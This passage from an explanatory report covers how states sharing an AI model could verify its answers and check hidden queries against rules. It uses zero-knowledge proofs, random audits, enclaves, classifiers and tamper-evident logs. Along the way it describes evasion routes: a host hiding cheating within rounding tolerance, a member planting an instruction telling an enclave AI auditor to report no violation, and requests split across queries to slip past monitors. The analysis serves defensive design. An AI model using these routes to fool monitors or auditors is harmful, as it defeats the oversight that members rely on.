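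1/(*v* − 31) + 1/(*v* − 203) + 1/(*v* − 31) = 2/(*v* − 31) + 1/(*v* − 203).

If E had claimed that the exponential of 1 is 4, the left side would include 1/(*v* − 41). No choice of counts for the table entries could then make the two sides equal, except at a few values of *v*. E proves the two sums by sumcheck as well, so A never sees the individual entries.

A table for one 16-bit input has 65,536 rows. A table for two such inputs would need more than four billion, so systems split large steps into smaller ones. According to *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the non-linear steps and the conversion of real numbers into whole numbers account for much of the computing time and memory that proofs use, and can reduce precision.

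Some proof systems also require someone to generate secret numbers during setup and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Five states that distrust one another should choose a system without this step.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Two years ago, it was difficult to prove even a small model's inference. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference by GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than an earlier system, ZKML. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkGPT was a partial implementation that covered a single token. DeepProve proves the whole answer by certifying the finished sequence of tokens, which avoids a proof whose size would grow with the square of the text's length. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and a member can check the result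 in 1 to 3.7 seconds.

At 86 tokens a minute, one prover would take about 20 days to prove the 2.5 million answer tokens the members receive each day, so the members would need about 20 provers to keep up. Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. However, GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

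In November 2026 this gap became much smaller. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens a second.

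The Israeli start-up Attestable sells to companies and governments, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. It reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls these alpha results and had not named its proof system by 12 August, so outsiders could not examine its security claims.

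The table applies these speeds to the running example. The last column assumes that all 12.5 million daily tokens need proving, because a proof has to cover the query as well as the answer, and it is not always clear whether a published speed includes both.

| System and model | Tokens proved | Checking one proof | Provers for the answers alone | Provers for queries and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
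| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 174 a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | 10 | 50 |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 86 a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | 20 | 101 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 53 a second | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 110 a second | 17 s | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Two H100s would therefore be enough to prove every answer from a 400-billion-parameter model, even though Anthropic found that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A commercial service that runs its GPUs at full capacity could not sustain that overhead, but the members' traffic averages only 145 tokens a second, which leaves the eight H100s that serve Maverick almost idle.

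The members would also have some smaller computing and data requirements. Before the first query, E spends 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests, or almost nine years of the members' traffic. A's client downloads 6.5 MB once. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. A could check 1,000 such requests in about six hours on one thread, but its queries and answers are more than twice as long, so checking them would take longer.

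Proving a leading model's answers could still take much more computing power than proving Maverick's. If proving time grows in proportion to the weights in use, a model with ten times Maverick's active weights would require about 13 H100s. The proof must also cover any hidden reasoning tokens. With 5,000 of them behind every answer, the daily token total would triple, and the members would need about 40 H100s. A coalition that can build such a model could afford that, but nobody has yet demonstrated proving at this scale.

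The software is also new. Anthropic warns that the scientific paper, the formal description of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. The faster verifier for everyday use agreed with the reference verifier on every test. The program that makes the cryptographic proofs has not been formally checked in this way. A mistake there should not let a false answer through, because rejecting false answers depends on the verifier, but it could leak information about the weights.

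### Checking a sample of the answers

If proving every answer costs too much, the members can check some of them at random. Suppose they check each answer with probability *p*, and E does not know which ones when it answers. A false answer escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If E falsifies *m* answers, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *m* times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

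1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With *p* = 1 per cent, the members check about 50 of the 5,000 daily answers. If E falsifies 300 answers, the probability that none of them is checked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the members catch E with about 95 per cent probability. This probability is the same whether E falsifies the 300 in one day or over a month, provided the checks continue.

By the same formula, random checks catch a single false answer with probability *p*, so E could falsify only its reply about A's network and have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. If it misled A once a week for a year, the members would have a 41 per cent chance of noticing. A can improve its odds by choosing what to check, for instance by demanding proofs for its ten most important answers every day and sampling the rest. Jin and colleagues recommend such targeted checks because an attacker cannot know the customer's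 priorities in advance.

E must commit to what it calculated before it learns which answers the members will check. Otherwise, it could run the agreed model for those answers only. In IMMACULATE, the host records the data used to choose each token, at most about 1 KB per token, and sends a commitment with the answer. The auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary user, then reveals himself after the reply and demands proof for it. The recording slows the host by no more than about 1 per cent.

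Guo and colleagues designed this for a host that wants to save money. They assume that it cheats on at least a tenth of all queries and never spends extra computation on deceiving its users. Under these assumptions, about 3,000 checks expose the host with 95 per cent probability, even if a check recognises only one false answer in a hundred. That is a negligible share of the traffic for a service with billions of requests a day, but for the five members it is 60 per cent of a day's traffic, or 2 per cent of a month's. Neither assumption holds for a state that wants to mislead A on one subject.

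The auditor's disguise is also harder to maintain among five members than among millions of customers, since E knows roughly what a defence ministry asks. It would be better for A to do the auditing itself, choosing which of its real queries to check after it has sent them.

### Why two honest GPUs give different answers

One way to check an answer is to run the agreed model again on the same query and compare the results, but these can differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software and the number of queries in progress.

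These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. The model then continues from different text, and the answers diverge.

Guo and colleagues therefore replay the finished answer on a high-precision reference version of the model, forcing it to choose the host's tokens, and compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token. A distance of 0.1 means that the versions place a tenth of the probability on different tokens. With Llama 3 70B, an honest host exceeded this distance for 0.017 per cent of tokens, compared with 1.7 per cent for a host that rounded its numbers to 8 bits instead of 16, and 11 per cent for one that substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. With thresholds set so that an honest host would be wrongly accused less than once in 100,000 requests, a single check detected a substituted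 model with 42 to 99 per cent probability, depending on the model and the questions. It detected the coarser rounding with only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent probability.

Any tolerance for numerical error leaves some room to cheat. Jin and colleagues found that with a common 16-bit number format, honest errors were large enough for an attacker to hide within them. Errors in 32-bit arithmetic were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but 32-bit numbers take up twice the memory.

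E can also exploit the randomness in most chatbots, which pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. If several tokens are plausible, E can choose the one that suits it and claim that it was drawn at random. The members can prevent this by deriving the random numbers from one secret held by A and another held by E, both committed before the query arrives.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the rounding problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. But the proof then covers only the whole-number version of the model, so E must also answer with that version. Guo and colleagues consider that version too inefficient on GPUs for commercial services.

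### Who may repeat a secret calculation

Repeating a calculation requires both the query and the weights. E has both, but E is the party under suspicion. A has only the query, and the other members should have neither the query nor, in most designs, a complete copy of the weights.

Guo et al. and Jin et al. both run the check in an enclave at the host, which returns only the verdict. Guo et al.'s prototype uses Intel's TDX, and a check takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original run on GPUs. If E has stolen the enclave's signing key, it can approve its own false answers, so these methods avoid the computation of a full proof by trusting the chip maker again.

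Ordinary enclaves may have too little memory for a large model. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, therefore divides the model's layers into blocks. E records the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends A their hashes. Later, A picks a block at random, and the enclave recalculates only that block and checks that the result matches the recorded numbers within a tolerance. Jin and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 10 catches the provider with about 65 per cent probability.

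If E runs a different model throughout, checking any block will reveal it. But if E alters a few layers in one of ten blocks, checking a single random block finds the alteration only one time in ten. In the running example, *p* would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 false answers would fall from 95 to 26 per cent. A would have to check all ten blocks of each sampled answer to restore the chance to 95 per cent.

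*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the host's work further. The host commits to every intermediate value and then opens a few random paths from the answer back to the query. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee for each answer. On Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the method detected several ways of faking the intermediate values.

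The same paper describes a protocol for two competing hosts. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until he finds the first step where they disagree, then recalculates only that step. For a million steps this takes about 20 rounds. The protocol would work well for two rival members that both hold the weights, but both would see the query. They would also first have to agree on arithmetic that rounds identically on both machines.

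A can also delay the check until its negotiations are over and the query no longer matters. It could then give the query to an auditor who is allowed to use the weights, and the auditor could compare the old answer with E's commitment. At 1 KB per answer token, E would have to store about 2.5 GB a day, or less than 1 TB a year. A late check would not undo the damage from a false answer, but E would risk discovery for years.

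### Hiding the weights and hiding the query

All of E's proofs so far keep the weights secret from A, but none keeps the query secret from E, which needs it in plain text to calculate the answer and then the proof. Cryptographers often advertise such systems as private, but they protect only the privacy of the model's owner. A proof from E makes A's ministry more certain of the answer without hiding its question from E.

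Methods that hide the query do not automatically prove that the agreed model gave the answer. In their comparison, Peng and colleagues rate the ability to verify results as absent in homomorphic encryption and limited in MPC and enclaves. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) describe a way to add some verification, with little extra computation, to a system that already hides the query. A's client inserts three test tokens at random places in the encrypted text and sets the model so that they do not affect the real query. The client knows in advance what scores the model should give for these tokens. If the returned scores match, the host very probably used the right model, because it could not tell the test tokens from the others.

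In their experiments, honest rounding differences moved the scores by at most 10.9 in total. A different model, coarser rounding or even one step of further training on a single text moved them by at least 471. A host guessing the positions of the three test tokens in a 2,000-token query would have about one chance in 1.3 billion. But a host that left out a random half of the tokens would keep all three test tokens about one time in eight, and one that left out a single token would almost certainly pass. The method therefore detects a substituted model much better than a corrupted answer. It also requires the weights to be public and a trusted party to calculate the expected scores beforehand.

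| Method | Weights hidden from A | Query hidden from E |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof by E | yes | no |
| Random checks in an enclave (IMMACULATE, AFTUNE) | yes | no |
| Test tokens in an encrypted query | no | yes |
| Gupta and colleagues' two-server protocol | no | yes |
| Model running in an attested enclave | yes | yes, if the chip holds |

The members could close the gap in the first row by letting a group of computers produce the proof from shares of the query, or by having E prove that it calculated correctly on ciphertext. Either would multiply one large overhead by another. Running both the model and the prover in an enclave is more practical. The query's secrecy then depends on the chip, but the correctness of the answer does not. If E steals a signing key, it can read A's network plan but cannot pass off an altered model's advice as the agreed model's. The prover has to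 be inside the enclave because it works on the unencrypted query. FlashProve would therefore need a protected GPU and about 290 GB of protected memory beside it.

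## Checking a hidden query against a rule

A proof that the agreed model wrote an answer does not show that the question followed the rules. The members therefore also need a *rule check*, a procedure that decides whether a query or an answer breaks an agreed rule. It must work on text that the other members cannot read. A human auditor can use judgement to apply a rule such as "nothing about biological weapons", but cryptography can only hide or prove a calculation, so the members first have to turn each rule into a program that takes a query and returns pass or fail.

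### Turning the three rules into tests

Two of the three rules can be tested exactly, meaning that each test has one right result for every input. Anonymous tokens can enforce the quota without linking queries to names, as with archive lookups. For the clearance rule, A's security agency can issue a signed certificate to each cleared person. The person's computer then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a validly signed, unexpired certificate, without revealing whose it is. The other members still depend on A's agency to certify only people it has cleared.

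The members could enforce the forbidden list by banning certain words. That rule would be exact and easy to prove, but it would block a vet's question about anthrax in cattle and allow a question about growing the same bacterium if the question didn't name it. The practical alternative is a *classifier*, a model trained on examples that gives each text a score. A text fails if its score is above a set threshold. The members can then enforce only "this classifier, with these weights, scores the query below this threshold", which is not quite the rule in their treaty. The classifier will raise some false alarms and miss some violations, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

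### Commit, prove, match

When E cannot read A's query, A rather than E has to run the test and convince the others of the result, using a method known as *commit-and-prove*.

1. The members agree on the test program, including any classifier's weights and threshold, and record its hash.
2. A writes its query and publishes a commitment to it.
3. A makes a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a text that matches this commitment, and the agreed test passes it".
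4. E checks the proof. It learns that the committed text passes, and nothing more.
5. A submits the query in hidden form. The system that runs the model checks that this query matches the commitment and refuses to answer if it does not.

Without the fifth step, A could prove that a question about fishing quotas is harmless and then send a different one. How the system matches the two depends on how it hides the query. An enclave can decrypt the query and recompute the commitment, but it could also run the test itself, so the proof adds little in that case. Under MPC, no single computer has the whole text, so the members need a commitment that works on shares.

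Suppose the query is the number 3 and A's random number is 4. The computers count in a circle of 11 this time, so 14 is the same as 3 and 15 the same as 4. A's commitment is 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 23. A splits the query into 8 for B and 6 for C, and the random number into 9 for B and 6 for C. B calculates 2⁸ × 3⁹ and gets a remainder of 8, while C calculates 2⁶ × 3⁶ and gets 12. They publish these results, and 8 × 12 = 96 also leaves 4, so the shares match the commitment. If A had tried to substitute a different query by giving C a query share of 7 instead of 6, C would have got 1, and the product would have been 8 instead of 4. With numbers of realistic length, A cannot find a second query that fits the same commitment, provided nobody chose the bases (here 2 and 3) with a hidden relation between them.

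With homomorphic encryption, A proves one more fact, namely that the ciphertext it sends to E encrypts the committed text.

### Filters for encrypted traffic

Paul Grubbs and colleagues applied this idea to internet traffic in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022). A middlebox is a device between a network's users and the internet, such as a school's website filter. Encryption hides the traffic the filter is meant to check, so administrators often forbid encryption or insist on reading everything. In the 2022 design, the user's computer sends the filter a proof that the text inside its encrypted message obeys the policy. The server at the other end needs no changes.

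The encrypted message replaces the commitment, but it does not fix the text by itself. For example, a cipher might add a secret digit to a message digit and keep the last digit of the sum. The ciphertext 9 is then a 2 under the key 7, but a 5 under the key 4. A user who sent a forbidden 2 could truthfully prove that 9 decrypts to a permitted 5 under some key. Common internet ciphers have a related weakness, so the user must also prove that the key is the one it agreed with the server at the start of the connection, whose setup the filter observed.

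The proof then picks out the name of the requested website and shows that it is not on the blocked list. If the list is in alphabetical order, the proof only needs to show that the name falls between two neighbouring entries.

The most favourable setting was a filter for website names on a long-lived connection. There, the filter checked a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, and the user's computer took several seconds to make one. Other uses took tens of seconds, and the user might have to store hundreds of megabytes of data for the proof system. Zombie, a 2024 successor, did most of the proving in the idle time between requests and cut the delay for the same kind of filter to under 300 milliseconds.

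The auditor could put such a filter on the line from A to E and learn only that each query passes. E would still read the query, unless the encrypted connection ended inside an enclave. The test would also be much larger, because a 2,000-token query has about 9,000 characters and a website name has at most 253, and because judging a query's subject is far more complex than looking up a name in a list.

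### Proving a classifier's score

The proofs of inference already cover the matrix products and table lookups that make up most of a classifier's work, but the comparison with the threshold is new. Suppose a classifier measures three warning signs in a text at strengths 2, 0 and 1, multiplies them by the weights 1, 4 and 2, and adds the results to get a score of 4. The highest permitted score is 5. If A published its score, the others would learn how close the query came to the limit, so A proves only that the gap, 5 − 4 = 1, is not negative.

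A writes the gap as three hidden binary digits, 0, 0 and 1. A then proves that the digits represent the gap in binary and that each digit *d* satisfies *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. With a score of 6, the gap would be −1. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around, so −1 becomes the largest number in the system, which does not fit into three binary digits.

At the speed Attestable reports for its 31-billion-parameter model, A would need 38 seconds to prove a 2,000-token query. Its 1,000 daily queries would take ten and a half hours, so each member would need one H100 at home. This assumes that proving is as fast when the prover hides the text instead of the weights. A smaller classifier would take less compute but would probably be less accurate.

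A needs a copy of the classifier to make these proofs. It can therefore try different wordings until one passes, and nobody else sees the failed attempts.

### Scoring encrypted text

In another arrangement, an outside auditor keeps the classifier and receives ciphertext. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, designed one for companies that use AI agents, programs that act through tools such as email. A company may want the auditor to check each action before the agent carries it out. In their example, an agent may read internal prices but may send only the public version of a quotation to one named customer. To check a message, the auditor would need the instructions, the recipient and the text, all of which are confidential.

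Their system, SealCall, works in four steps.

1. A trusted program on the company's side selects the relevant text and turns it, together with features such as the name of the tool, into a list of numbers, 256 in the configuration they timed.
2. The program encrypts the list with the homomorphic scheme CKKS and sends it to the auditor.
3. The auditor's server holds encrypted lists for 16 known unsafe actions. It multiplies the new list by each of them, number by number, and adds up the products. A high sum means that the two are similar.
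4. The company's program decrypts the 16 sums and blocks the action if the highest one reaches the threshold.

With two numbers instead of 256, an action might be (0.6, 0.8) and the unsafe examples might be (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.96 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 would block the action.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions from public test suites, of which 535 were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.840 out of a possible 1. It raised false alarms on 11.2 per cent of the safe actions. In a second setting, they chose the threshold to allow at most 10 per cent false alarms on the calibration data. On new cases, the false alarm rate was 15.3 per cent, and the system found 82.3 per cent of the unsafe actions.

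The encryption did not cause these errors, since the encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 comparisons. Encrypted scoring was also fast. Each query took 0.176 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the auditor's server could score the members' 5,000 daily queries in about 15 minutes. With preparation included, but not the network, each query took 0.663 seconds. The classifier was the weak part. A simpler method, which adds up weighted signals as in the small example above, was both faster and more accurate (0.913, with 8.9 per cent false alarms).

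A further test by Luo and colleagues is more worrying for the five members. It used 80 situations, each with a permitted and a forbidden case in two wordings. The two cases involved the same action and differed only in the circumstances, such as who had authorised it or for what purpose. SealCall did not get all four versions right in any situation. On the main test, a classifier given little more than the tool's name scored 0.846, while SealCall scored 0.812 at the same setting, so surface features explain much of the success there.

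SealCall also assumes that the company wants the check to work, so the company prepares the input, holds the key and acts on the result. In the coalition, A would be checking itself, and it could encrypt the numbers for a harmless text or decrypt a bad result and ignore it. To rule this out, A would again need commit-and-prove, to show that the numbers come from its committed query and that the decrypted result passes. The auditor's server must also be honest, because a malicious one could return a false score.

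The method keeps the unsafe examples encrypted on the server, which is useful because the members may not want to circulate a collection of model questions about weapons. But the holder of the key can extract the examples, as Luo and colleagues point out. If A sends the list (1, 0), the returned sum is the first number of the example, and (0, 1) gives the second. Hiding the examples from A would require a protocol that returns only the verdict.

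With MPC, the computers that hold shares of the query can run the classifier on the shares and jointly reveal a single bit, pass or fail, before they run the large model. A cannot ignore the result because it does not control the computers. BERT-Base is about the right size for a simple classifier. Huang and colleagues timed it on 128 tokens at a time, so a 2,000-token query would make 16 pieces. Processing the pieces together would take three to eight minutes on their fastest long-distance line. A forbidden request spread over several pieces might pass, because the classifier would check each piece separately.

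### An AI auditor inside an enclave

An enclave is fast enough to run a much better classifier. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts a language model in the enclave as the auditor. The owner of some confidential data starts the enclave, and an outsider checks its attestation and then asks questions. The model can list, read and search the owner's files, up to 50 times per question in the suggested settings. It may return only true, false, unsure or error. A fixed filter blocks anything else, in case the outsider tricks the model into revealing more.

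Each reply is one of four options and so conveys at most two bits, which limits a session of 40 questions to 80 bits. As Rowstron notes, this is far too little to copy a model's weights or a 256-bit key. But 32 yes-or-no questions can reveal the internet address of A's mail server. Here too, the members should therefore fix the question in advance, for instance "Does this concern a subject on the list?"

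Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implements the system that the paper describes. As a control he paired papers with the wrong code, and the auditor distinguished these pairs from the correct ones. This is evidence that a model can check a loosely worded property, but the papers' owners were not trying to fool it. A member that wants to pass a forbidden query could add a line instructing the auditor to report no violation. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text from the model without making the audit worse. His system records a chain of hashes of everything the auditor read, so that the owner cannot deny the trick if someone later discovers it.

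The quality of the check depends on the model. Small open models fit into the enclave. Rowstron's prototype can also call an outside model such as Gemini or GPT, but the provider then sees part of the data. He expects GPUs with enclave support to make this choice unnecessary.

| Where the classifier runs | Who can read the query | Time for one query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A, with a proof | only A | about 38 s (31 billion parameters, one H100) | A can rehearse wordings unseen |
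| At an auditor, on ciphertext | only A | 0.66 s (SealCall, without network) | A prepares the input and decrypts the result |
| On several computers, on shares | only A, if their owners do not collude | 3 to 8 minutes (BERT-Base) | collusion, small classifier |
| In an enclave at E | A and the enclave | close to ordinary speed | E may break the chip |

### Violations that span many queries

All these methods check one query at a time, so a careful violator can split a request across several queries. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they may be preparation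 for an attack.

A can extend commit-and-prove to such cases without proving its whole history again each time. Suppose the members assign two points to a question about a weakness, two to one about remote access and three to one about avoiding detection, with a limit of six points in any month. E keeps a commitment to A's running total. With each query, A sends a commitment to the new total and proves that this total equals the old one plus the points for the query and does not exceed six. E accepts only a proof that starts from the latest commitment, so A cannot reuse an earlier, lower total. If A asked one question of each kind in a month, the third would bring the total to seven, and A could not make the proof.

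This works for sums, but a points system is a crude substitute for a person reading the three questions together. It also misses two members who split the questions between them, with A asking about the weakness and B about remote access.

An enclave could store all the members' queries and compare them. Thirty days of queries come to 300 million tokens, or little more than a gigabyte, so storage is not an obstacle. But the enclave could then no longer erase its keys after each session, and a single break-in would expose a month of queries from five governments.

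### How OpenAI and Anthropic check for misuse

AI companies ran into the same problem with business customers in 2026. Many had *zero data retention*, an agreement that the company keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. In June, Anthropic began to keep all traffic to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days regardless of earlier agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. It promised not to train on the data and to log every human access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and that reviewers it approves can read it. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because this would have exposed its secret test questions.

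Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but considered it essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The prompts and answers stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls. Automated systems scan the content, and if they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer, but cannot open the content.

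News of Anthropic's alternative leaked the next day. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service that stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, while Anthropic's automated monitoring scans a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. Anthropic developed the service with more than 100 customers, including large banks, whose rules often limit who may see legal or financial material. Until the service was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention.

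| | Anthropic, since June 2026 | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic, for 30 days | customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | customer's cloud account |
| What scans it | automated systems | automated systems | automated systems |
| What the company's staff can see | flagged text, with logging | category and severity of the alert | no routine review of the text |
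| Who examines an alert | the company | the customer; the company decides on enforcement | the customer |

*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report of 28 November, dates the start of OpenAI's rollout of AI that protects corporate queries during processing to September. By late November, only a small group of companies had access, and OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch. Anthropic had opened its system to business customers in beta.

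A customer who disagrees with an alert can check its own records and may send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal or to explain legitimate work, but that text is then no longer secret from OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, notes that OpenAI said little about how it would handle false alarms. The promise that nobody looks also has an exception for images. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

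Outsiders can verify very little of this. OpenAI announced a technical white paper for September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until it appeared, nobody outside the company could test the claim that the system follows patterns without any employee reading the text. The November report on the rollout does not mention such a paper. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes the stronger objection that "our employees cannot see it" differs from "our systems cannot see it", because the scanning software has to decrypt the text wherever it is stored. When that comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria for an alert. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation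 can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He thinks the design is feasible but verification is difficult.

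Neither of the newer systems would work unchanged among the five members, because both are designed for customers who want to catch misuse. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its account, so it makes sense to alert the bank. If A's own intelligence service is preparing an attack on B, alerting A's government would achieve nothing. OpenAI's version is closer to what the members need, since an outside auditor would learn "member A, network attack, high severity" and could suspend A's access. But the text would be stored on A's servers, so A could delete the incriminating part or give the scanner a harmless substitute. The scanner would have to check the stored text against the commitments A made when it sent each query, and the model would have to stop answering A whenever A withheld its key.

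### Fifty false alarms for every half a true one

Suppose that one query in 10,000 breaks the rule on forbidden subjects, and that the classifier raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Of the 5,000 daily queries, half a query on average is a violation, or one every two days. The remaining 4,999.5 produce about 50 false alarms. Even if the classifier never misses a violation, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

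*b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*),

where *b* is the share of queries in breach, *d* the share of violations that the classifier finds and *f* the false-alarm rate. Since *b* is so small, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Half of the alarms would be real only if *f* fell to about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than assumed.

Measured rates are much higher than 1 per cent. SealCall's 11.2 per cent would mean 560 false alarms a day, although ordinary requests, such as summarising a treaty, would probably cause fewer, because SealCall's safe cases came from test suites built around attacks. Better classifiers reduce false alarms, but not by a factor of a hundred. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI's new classifier for abuse images cut the number of images needing human review by 48 per cent, while finding roughly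 as many real cases. The same improvement on a 1 per cent rate would leave the members with about 26 alarms a day.

### If every alarm opens a query

If the members let the auditor read each flagged query, he would open ten innocent queries per member per day, or about 18,000 a year in all, to find some 180 violations. These false alarms are only 1 per cent of the traffic, but they do not fall evenly. When A's defence ministry asks about weak points in its own network, the text looks much like a question from an attacker. The difference lies in who owns the network, and SealCall failed on this kind of distinction. If A sends 20 such queries a day and the classifier flags half of them, those ten account for all of A's false alarms, and the auditor would read half of A's most sensitive questions.

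This gives the members an incentive to manipulate the threshold. If E's intelligence service can access what the auditor reads, E gains from a lower threshold, because each additional false alarm reveals another of A's queries to the auditor. E can defend the lower threshold as caution about biological weapons.

The members can respond to an alarm without revealing the query, most simply by refusing to answer or by passing the query to a weaker model. Anthropic passes some questions about cyber attacks, biology and chemistry from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which it says happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If the members do the same, a false alarm means that A gets a worse answer to a question about its own defences. A real violator loses little, since he can reword the question and try again, unless the members also limit the number of failed attempts.

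A second, stronger classifier inside the enclave could examine only the flagged queries. If it cleared 99 of 100 false alarms and confirmed nine of ten violations, the members would receive 0.5 false alarms and 0.45 real alarms a day. That calculation is optimistic, because the second classifier is likely to misclassify many of the same queries as the first. If it cleared only 80 of 100 false alarms, ten a day would remain.

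The members could also give the auditor only the number of alarms per member. Each member would normally have about ten a day, give or take three, so one forbidden query a day from D would not stand out. Over 100 days, D would have about 1,100 alarms when the expected number is 1,000, give or take 32, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. However, a border crisis that made D ask more about its own networks would also raise the count. To tell the two apart, someone has to read at least a few of D's queries, and no member should be able to do so with a key that it holds alone.

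## Tamper-evident logs and shared keys for opening them

To read some of D's queries after 100 days of alarms, the auditor needs an unaltered record of them. E keeps that record on its own disks and could delete or rewrite any part of it. A *tamper-evident log* lets anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of it detect such changes, though it does not prevent them. *Threshold decryption* then lets an agreed number of members open a single entry together, but no member can open one alone.

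### Eight entries in a chain and in a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. E hashes each new entry together with the previous code, so the latest code depends on the whole log. A toy hash of two numbers could multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. (Unlike a real hash, this one is easy to cheat.) Suppose the log has eight entries, whose hashes are 14, 52, 37, 80, 65, 21, 98 and 43. Starting from 0 and using the previous code as the first number, the chain runs 98, 58, 33, 59, 32, 43, 15, 46, and the members write down the 46. If E later alters the third entry so that its hash becomes 38, the chain ends in 47 instead.

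Chains are slow to check. To confirm that the third entry is in the log, A needs the 58 and the hashes of all five later entries. The members' 5,000 daily queries add up to about 1.8 million entries a year, so checking a randomly chosen entry in a year's log would take 29 MB of hashes on average. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give 800 MB, which they reduce to 3 KB with a *Merkle tree*. This is the same pairwise hashing that protected the archive of stored answers, and the single hash left at the end is called the *root*.

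| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Root | 82 |
| Groups of four | 15, 91 |
| Pairs | 6, 71, 42, 95 |
| Entries | 14, 52, 37, 80, 65, 21, 98, 43 |

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, E sends A the codes 80, 6 and 91. A combines the entry's code, 37, with 80 to get 71, then 6 with 71 to get 15, and then 15 with 91 to get 82, which is the root.

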